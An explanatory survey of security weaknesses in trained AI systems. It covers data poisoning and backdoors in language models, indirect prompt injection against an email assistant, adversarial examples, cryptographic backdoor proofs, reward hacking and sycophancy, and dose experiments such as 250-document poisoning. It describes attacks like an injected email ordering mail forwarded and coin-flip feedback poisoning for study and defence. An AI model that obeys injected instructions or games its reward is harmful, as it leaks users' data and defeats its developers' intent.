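# Security weaknesses inside AI systems: flawed training data, brittle behaviour and proxy objectives

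## How a trained AI system can be attacked through what it has learned

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, developers fit a program to data instead of writing out its rules. The result is a model, a set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a photograph or an email, into an output, such as a label or a summary. Ordinary software passes inputs to the model, and an attacker can target either the software or the model.

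Some attacks on AI systems exploit what a model has learned. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent published a video of attacks on Tesla cars, one of which used a sticker on the road to mislead a model in the car and make the car veer while driving. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, opens with this scene, in which the driver might take the sticker for a paint smudge. Other attacks are ordinary hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recounts one from late 2022, when somebody uploaded a malicious package to the public index from which Python programmers install code. The package had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and computers that installed it sent out user names and private files. The same trick works on software that has nothing to do with AI.

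Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems through what they have learned. It starts with the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can influence a system or get information from it. Training adds points of attack that older software did not have.

### An email assistant, from web pages to inbox

A company might use a language model (a model that produces text) to build an assistant that summarises a user's email and sends replies on request. The developers build the assistant in stages, and people outside the company can influence some part of each stage.

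Training begins with pretraining, in which developers collect text from the public web and train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, more than any staff could read. Anyone who publishes a web page therefore has some chance of contributing to the training data. Attackers also have surer methods. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, for example, so an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace the old page with new text.

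Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. Anyone who publishes a training dataset as a list of web addresses can include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that show whether a page has changed since the list was published, but these don't detect pages that were malicious from the start.

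A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer requests, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of good answers written by people. They may gather these answers from many contributors, any of whom can insert malicious examples. Many companies also skip pretraining and start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that someone else has trained and released. In that case, an attacker may have built the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in such models survived the next developer's fine-tuning, and others in which backdoors survived additional safety training.

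The next stage is training on a reward. People compare the assistant's answers, and the developers use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers. They then adjust the assistant towards text that scores highly. Both paid annotators and ordinary users supply such judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that people had left on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, and the researchers did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data. They also trained the chatbot with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which limits what a hostile user could do through the reactions alone.

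Finally, the developers deploy the assistant, connecting it to a mailbox and to functions such as forwarding a message. They put standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the software pastes the messages into the same stream of text. A stranger can now attack the assistant by sending an email, without any access to its training. If the email contains a sentence ordering the assistant to forward the last ten messages to some address, the model may treat that sentence as a command. Text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when it appears in material the model reads. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) that could send data out through the documents the assistant retrieves.

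The stages also form a loop. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system that is periodically fine-tuned on data from its daily operation. A hostile message that fails when it is sent may still end up in the data used for a later round of training.

### Three weaknesses, by accident and by attack

Training data can be flawed by mistake or because someone has corrupted it. Lohn points out that training does not separate the patterns a developer wants from those the developer doesn't, such as human bias. The model learns both, even if nobody intended it to. An attacker can exploit this by creating false precedent. For example, to get malware past an antivirus program that learns from the code it encounters, the attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles the malware. The antivirus model may then classify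 similar code as safe and let the malware through.

A model is brittle if it fails sharply on inputs that differ slightly, or in an unforeseen way, from those it handles well. Sunglasses make it harder for a face-recognition system to recognise someone, but most people who wear them aren't trying to evade recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop convened by Georgetown and Stanford universities, uses this example to show how hard it is to distinguish ordinary behaviour from an attack.

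Lohn gave a common image classifier a picture of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown, and the classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then used openly published techniques to make changes that a person would have trouble noticing, and the classifier labelled the altered picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and using one is called an evasion attack.

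A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers use to train or score a system, in place of what they want from it. For the email assistant, the reward model's score stands in for people's approval, and their approval stands in for a good answer. Misaligned optimisation is pursuing the proxy until it departs from the designer's purpose, and reward hacking is scoring well without doing the intended task. Users tend to approve of flattery, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic without being attacked. OpenAI disclosed such a problem in 2025.

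*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the same gap. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers thumbs up or down, but can't write the model's answers. The prompt asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on one side and a false statement on the other. Whenever the false statement comes up, the attacker gives it a thumbs up. The coin flip matters because the model has to produce the falsehood sometimes, so that there is something to reward, but not always, or training would have little left to increase. In simulated feedback on models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, hundreds of these interactions were enough to make the falsehood appear in other contexts.

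The researchers used only 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and one user of a large service would supply a far smaller share. The attack also counts as data poisoning, since feedback is training data. The three weaknesses overlap, and a single attack can use more than one.

Musser and colleagues adopt a standard definition from computer security, in which a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Under this definition, a defect in a trained model is a vulnerability when someone can trigger the failure on purpose and gain by doing so.

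Suppose an AI assistant that summarises emails omits the date from one summary in ten thousand. If nobody can predict which emails cause this, it is a minor defect. But suppose a supplier finds wording that causes the omission every time and uses it to hide a cancellation deadline. The failure rate for that supplier's emails is then 100%, and the old average doesn't reflect the risk to the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a battery to explain the difference between safety and security. How often the battery fails is a safety question, while how easily an adversary can make it fail from a distance is a security question.

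Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an attacker out of their taxonomy. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it separates related problems, because accidental failures and attacks often involve the same mechanism. An attacker can deliberately look for the kind of odd failure that a tester finds by chance.

### What the attacker can see, change and gain

Whether a weakness matters in practice depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wrote one for just this sort of assistant. The attacker wants the model to issue a function call that sends private data out. They control the text of an email, *a*, and cannot touch the user's request, *x*. They may have an idea of what the user tends to ask, but they do not know the private data, *d*. They therefore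 need one text that works across many users, and look for the *a* that maximises the average, over requests and private data, of

*S*(*M*(*x*, *d*, *a*), *d*)

Here *M*(*x*, *d*, *a*) is the model's output when *x*, *d* and *a* are all in its context, and *S* is 1 if that output contains the call with the data in the correct format and 0 otherwise. The attacker cannot compute the true average because they have not seen the real requests or secrets. So they invent users and secrets, tune the text against those, and hope it also works on the real ones.

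The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. In the security test that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, an attack succeeds if the model sends the user's secrets to the attacker's address and fails if it gives a plain summary of the email. A low rate can reflect weak capability rather than good security. The small model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did better than a larger model in the same family against two of the attack methods, and Google's researchers thought this was probably because it was less capable and so worse at following instructions, including the attacker's.

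Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might see the output probabilities but not the parameters. Researchers assume white-box access, which is generous to the attacker, to learn the worst case. The assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because many developers publish their models' parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attack texts computed on an open model can work on a closed one.

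Security engineers classify harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the assistant can suffer all three. It loses confidentiality when it forwards private mail to a stranger, integrity when it writes the summary that the attacker wants, and availability when an injected instruction sets it a task so long that the user never gets an answer. NIST's taxonomy adds misuse, where the user is the attacker and tries to get past the developer's restrictions. These categories work better for harms than for attacks, because the same technique can serve several goals. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST's taxonomy therefore gives model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) three separate entries.

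Flawed data, brittleness and proxy objectives can all make a model produce the wrong output, so the subject is mostly about integrity. Lohn observed in 2020 that integrity attacks had attracted the most attention and availability attacks the least. Even the leaked mailbox starts as an integrity failure, since the model has to follow the wrong instruction before it leaks anything. Stealing models and extracting private records from training data are confidentiality attacks with their own literature, and fall outside the subject.

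### Why repair is harder than fixing a bug

Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on websites, because a language model also receives instructions and data through one channel. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a box meant for a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. The programmer can find the faulty line and fix it by sending the command and the data to the database separately.

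That fix does not work for the assistant, because the model's parameters, rather than a line of code, determine which sentences count as commands. Shi and colleagues report that current models distinguish commands from other text imperfectly, and they describe an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. In their own work, training Gemini on examples of attacks made it harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but this does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

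Musser and colleagues explain why such vulnerabilities are hard to find and fix. A vulnerability usually comes from an interaction between the data and the training algorithm, so developers often cannot foresee it before they have trained the model. Testers cannot then try every possible input. Removing the vulnerability may mean retraining, which can be expensive, can worsen performance on non-malicious inputs, and sometimes does not work. When companies retrain continually, a flaw may also come and go between versions.

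The workshop's participants expected developers to leave AI systems online despite known vulnerabilities more often than they would ordinary software, and to limit the damage by other means. In Lohn's example, a car whose vision model misreads a stop sign may still stop if its radar picks up crossing traffic. For the email assistant, the equivalent might be software that asks the user before anything leaves the mailbox.

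Vassilev and colleagues warn that when hundreds of companies build on the same foundation model, its vulnerabilities can also affect a wide range of applications and their users. Musser and colleagues are more cautious, because attacks and fixes may not transfer well between versions that different firms have fine-tuned. They can both be right, depending on the flaw, and the uncertainty favours the attacker, who can test each product and needs only one that still fails. A developer who repairs the base model cannot be sure that products built on earlier copies are safe.

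### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Assessments of how serious these attacks are rest on very different kinds of evidence. A theorem can prove that, under stated assumptions, any system that learns in a certain way will have a certain weakness, but it can't show how often anyone exploits that weakness. Controlled experiments are better at showing cause and effect, because the researcher changes the data, the input or the objective and observes the result, but the researcher also chooses the setting. Shi and colleagues, for example, tested the model directly, without the further guardrails of Google's products. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to the network often has easier options.

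Records of deployed systems can show whether an attack has worked outside the laboratory. In 2023, Musser and colleagues cited some evidence of real attacks on deep-learning systems, though most attacks had taken place in research settings. Such records cannot show how often attacks occur, because victims may not notice an attack or may not report it. Surveys of organisations and experts record the attacks they have encountered or expect, so the results reflect their awareness as well as their exposure.

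Studying how policy documents treat a risk requires two methods, counting and close reading. Counting measures the breadth of coverage, which is the share of documents that mention the risk, and its depth, which is the share of those that set out detailed measures against it. Close reading is needed to judge whether a document explains how poisoning works or only lists it as a danger, but it covers few documents, and other readers may disagree with the judgement.

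## Theory: why learning from data leaves exploitable weaknesses

Training a model means solving an optimisation problem. The developer collects examples, each an input *x* with its correct answer *y*, and picks a loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), a number that rises as the answer from a model with parameters *θ* gets worse. The training algorithm then searches for the *θ* that minimises the average loss over the examples. Evasion, poisoning and proxy failure are also optimisation problems, and writing them out shows who does the searching in each.

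### The three weaknesses in symbols

In an evasion attack the model is finished, so *θ* no longer changes. The attacker adds a change *η* to one input and tries to

maximise *L*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*) over *η*, with no entry of *η* larger in size than *ε*.

The model receives a greyscale photograph as a list of numbers, one per pixel, and *η* is a list of the same length. The cap *ε* keeps each pixel so close to its original value that a viewer would not notice the change.

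Poisoning has two levels, because the attacker picks data and the developer then trains on it. If *C* is the clean data and *D* is what the attacker adds, the attacker tries to

maximise *A*(*θ*(*D*)) over *D*, where *θ*(*D*) minimises the average loss over *C* and *D* together.

*A* measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for instance how often a trigger produces the output they want. The size of *D* is usually limited. The problem is harder than evasion because the attacker seldom knows *C* and would have to train a whole model to find out exactly what one candidate *D* achieves.

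Proxy failure needs no attacker. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The designer cares about *G*(*π*), the value of the policy for the real goal, but can only compute a proxy *P*(*π*), so the training algorithm tries to

maximise *P*(*π*) over *π*, although the designer wants a high *G*(*π*).

### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. Researchers had earlier attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks.

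A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, the number of pixels in a 100-by-100 picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each input by up to 0.01, which is two or three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. To increase the output as much as possible, the attacker raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output, so 10,000 of them add 1.0. Reversing these changes lowers the output by 1.0 instead, so a picture that scored 0.4 above the threshold for "castle" ends up 0.6 below it.

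Changes of the same size but with random signs have almost no effect on the output. About half push it up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aimed change shifts the output a hundred times as far. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the aimed shift is *ε* × *m* × *n*, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than *ε*. A tester who adds random noise to a model's inputs and sees no effect has therefore learned very little about what an attacker could do.

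Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they are close enough, partly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. For a network, the slope of the loss with respect to each input takes the place of the weight, and the attack becomes

*η* = *ε* × sign(∇*L*),

where ∇*L* is the list of those slopes and "sign" replaces each one with +1 or −1. An attacker with white-box access can compute this in a moment.

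The results fitted the argument. When the attack was applied to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable to people. A nonlinear network that recognised all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% under attack. Training it on digits with random noise barely helped (86.2%), as expected given that random changes tend to cancel out, while training it on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. These models were small, and the robustness of current ones has to be tested by experiment.

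An attack can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear in the region around an input. The networks it studied are made of linear pieces joined together, so the researchers could identify the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. They found many, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The strict form of the linear argument is therefore false for these networks. A weaker form can still hold, because the total change in the loss is the sum of the changes across the pieces, and these add up if the slopes mostly keep their signs from one piece to the next.

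### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The linear argument applies to models that nobody has tampered with, but a dishonest trainer can also add weaknesses deliberately. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans, then tests it on applications the bank has held back. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that the company can keep a secret way to get any application approved, and that the bank's tests may not find it. The company could then sell applicants advice on which trailing digits of the loan amount to change.

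The definition involves an honest training algorithm, which returns a classifier *h*, and a dishonest one, which returns a classifier *h*′ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that *h*′ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h*′ from *h*, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier. Undetectability comes in a black-box form, in which the bank can only query the classifier, and a white-box form, in which it can read every weight. (Here the two terms describe the defender's access, not the attacker's.)

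The black-box construction uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a valid signature for a message and anyone can check it with a public key. The company treats part of each loan application as a message and another part, such as those trailing digits, as a possible signature. It adds a routine to the classifier that checks the signature and, if it is valid, overrides the normal answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Further training may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged.

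The white-box construction applies to a narrower class of models, random Fourier feature networks. These have a single hidden layer of cosine units with fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random number generator, drawing weights that look random but share a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and so flips the classifier's decision. Telling these weights from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis of much quantum-resistant encryption. A similar construction for another one-layer network assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

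These assumptions are unproven, but a bank auditing its loan software is very unlikely to be able to break them. The larger gaps are in what the theorems cover. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the network, so white-box inspection might find it. Anyone who sees one loan application before and after the change can recover the better-hidden backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other. That backdoor also depends on weights that stay random. Developers normally start from random weights and then train all of them, and the 2022 work leaves open whether the backdoor would survive this training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that a known random distribution gives the detector a natural standard of comparison, which is missing for a pretrained network with many layers.

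Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a different flaw in the lattice-based backdoor, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Its owner has no real advantage, because others can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good without the key. The paper's own construction does give the trainer an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The trainer plants a secret vector *z* such that *x* and *x* + *z* produce almost the same output for every input *x*, even though the two inputs differ greatly. If the first layer compresses an input of *n* numbers into *m* numbers, the trainer's advantage over any efficient rival grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*. The backdoor is also harder to detect, since with enough compression even unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered model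 from an honest one. But the theorem requires that the first layer be a random matrix that training does not change, that the later layers roughly preserve distances, and that the inputs be whole numbers, so it does not cover large language models, whose developers train the first layer too.

### What an outsider with only data can hide

The company in these proofs controls the model or its random numbers. Someone who plants web pages in a training set controls much less, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce undetectable backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a version of this limit for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples.

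The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. They apply it to a sample of inputs, attach the malicious answer to the triggers and normal answers to the rest, and the developer trains a model on the result. If the model then gives the malicious answer to new triggers and normal answers to other inputs, the training algorithm has learned the rule from that sample. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same algorithm. So the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

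Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the accuracy of the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance level when learning the rule meant solving a hard problem from cryptography.

The proof assumes that the defender has access to the model's weights and, more importantly, a representative set of correctly labelled triggers, which a company that has never caught an attack would not have. Kaneko treats obtaining such triggers as a separate question and accepts that an attacker can make it hard by making them rare. The theorem also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret rule. It therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a poisoned dataset, only that the attacker can't use this route to lock the backdoor.

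A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs. Their example is a program that adds numbers in clock-style arithmetic, where totals wrap around, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user draws a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. This works even if the program fails on *x* + *y*, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

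The trick works only if the correct answers have some structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that correct email summaries have such structure. A simpler defence, smoothing, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. It can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are, but a trainer who anticipates smoothing can use larger changes or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one.

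### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A proxy can fail without anyone planting anything. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *P* and a goal *G* hackable if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

*P*(*π*) < *P*(*π*′) and *G*(*π*) > *G*(*π*′).

A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, such that moving from *π* to *π*′ improves the score and makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

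Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is a hackable proxy, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom fixes this. The proxy still ignores the kitchen, but no choice of rooms now scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

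The fix fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. Another policy always cleans just the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though it does worse on the goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the goal does, unless the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. The proof is short when a policy can flip a weighted coin at the start and stick with the result. Take a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both, and follow the best one with probability *λ*. As *λ* goes from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily from lowest to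 highest. Any other policy therefore matches one of these mixtures on the goal and one on the proxy. If the two mixtures differ, a third mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair the two mixtures must therefore always be the same, so the rankings agree.

A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements will almost never match people's ranking of every possible behaviour. But Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true goal, even if training would never come across them. In their example, a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on the proxy and well on the goal. The result also changes if the robot is restricted to a finite list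 of policies, because useful unhackable proxies then always exist. Hackability shows that hacking is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the goal under a reference policy, such as the assistant before reward training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. Developers want to know whether the training made things worse, and this definition is closer to that question.

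Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is extreme. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points above average in true quality, so choosing high scores still selects better answers. If huge errors are much more common than huge quality, the very highest scores are mostly error. Raising the score further may then do nothing for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of the law, or harm it, which they call the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign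 Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

### When an outsider can exploit a proxy

An adversary, like the training algorithm, can exploit errors in the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term adversarial Goodhart for cases in which someone with different goals makes the measure fail. In their model, the regulator's measure is again the goal plus an error. Without changing the measure, the adversary only has to make their own interest correlate with the error, and the regulator then selects for both.

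Suppose the email assistant's annotators overrate confident answers. An advertiser fills the web with confident text that praises its product, and the assistant learns to write some answers in that style. When the developers reward the answers that annotators prefer, they reinforce the advertising along with the confidence, even though the advertiser has never rated an answer or seen the reward model.

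People can also react to a reward that the regulator offers. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to kill. They classify this as adversarial too, but *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the category is too broad to be useful. The term is also confusing because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies it to a model that manipulates its own reward, though it describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this. The difference between these cases matters for security because a threat model needs an attacker with a goal.

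Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study people who change themselves to suit a scoring rule. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit, and parents might respond by filling the attic with books they never read. In the model, the school publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A family with features *x* then moves to the features *z* that maximise

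*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*),

where *c* is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a family moves only if the cost is less than 2. This resembles evasion, with a price on the change where evasion has a cap.

Suppose each extra book costs 0.02 and the school wants to admit families that originally had more than 100 books. If it requires 101, any family that starts with at least two will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. If it requires 200, only families that started with more than 100 will, so the school admits exactly the families it wanted. However, deserving families with fewer than 200 books now have to buy more to get a place.

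Hardt and colleagues prove that the school can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when each position has a value and the cost of a move depends on the difference between the two positions' values. For general costs, they prove that finding a good rule is computationally intractable, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The model assumes that the school knows the costs and that families know the rule and respond perfectly. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable alternative, because it may leak and outsiders can often infer it from who gets in. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who want different outcomes from the same classifier.

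A proxy is therefore open to exploitation by outsiders when they can change what it measures, or what goes along with its errors, and would gain enough to justify the effort. Nobody outside the house can alter the cleaning robot's score or would profit from a dirty kitchen, so only the robot's own training exploits that proxy. Any parent can exploit the book count. If only trusted annotators rate the email assistant's answers, strangers can't vote for a falsehood, and flattery may arise from training alone. If the developers also use ratings from the public, a user can try the coin-flip attack of Hillel and colleagues.

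Private scoring does not protect the finished model, though. If the reward model overrates assistants that carry out every instruction quickly, and training turns this behaviour into a habit, anyone who can get an instruction into the user's inbox can exploit it, even though no outsider helped create it.

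## Experiments on corrupted and flawed training data

The optimisation problem for poisoning limits the data *D* that the attacker may add, but it doesn't specify how large *D* must be for the attack to work. For years researchers measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added copies of a proportion of the training images, each with a small mark and a wrong label, and trained a neural network on the result. One of their networks recognised traffic signs correctly but read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it.

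If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

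### A fixed share or a fixed number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four sizes were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, the researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they repeated each training run with three different random seeds.

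Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then writes gibberish. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses between at each step, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

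Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard training set. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poison was more than 20 times as diluted.

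Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could resume from the halfway point, adding text that switched from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned samples were packed into the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the same number of samples into fewer batches provides fewer of those updates.

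The researchers tested backdoors for compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text and has no refusals for a backdoor to switch off. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack succeeded. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result.

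The pretraining result therefore concerns backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or switch to German, both of which are easy to learn and easy to notice. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread through the training data. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the finding to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, well short of the largest commercial models.

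### Later tests of dose and model size

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar test on agents, which are models that act by calling other software. It covered 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest training set. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the training data.

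This supports the claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number was several times 250. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), by contrast, 90 poisoned samples were enough for an average success rate of 91% when the trigger was the length of the input. The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one training method. The finding that extra clean data does little to protect a model from this sort of attack generalises better.

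Larger models may also be more vulnerable to poisoned data. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues (2024) compared 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. Banerjee and Aarne cite the paper as a warning about scale.

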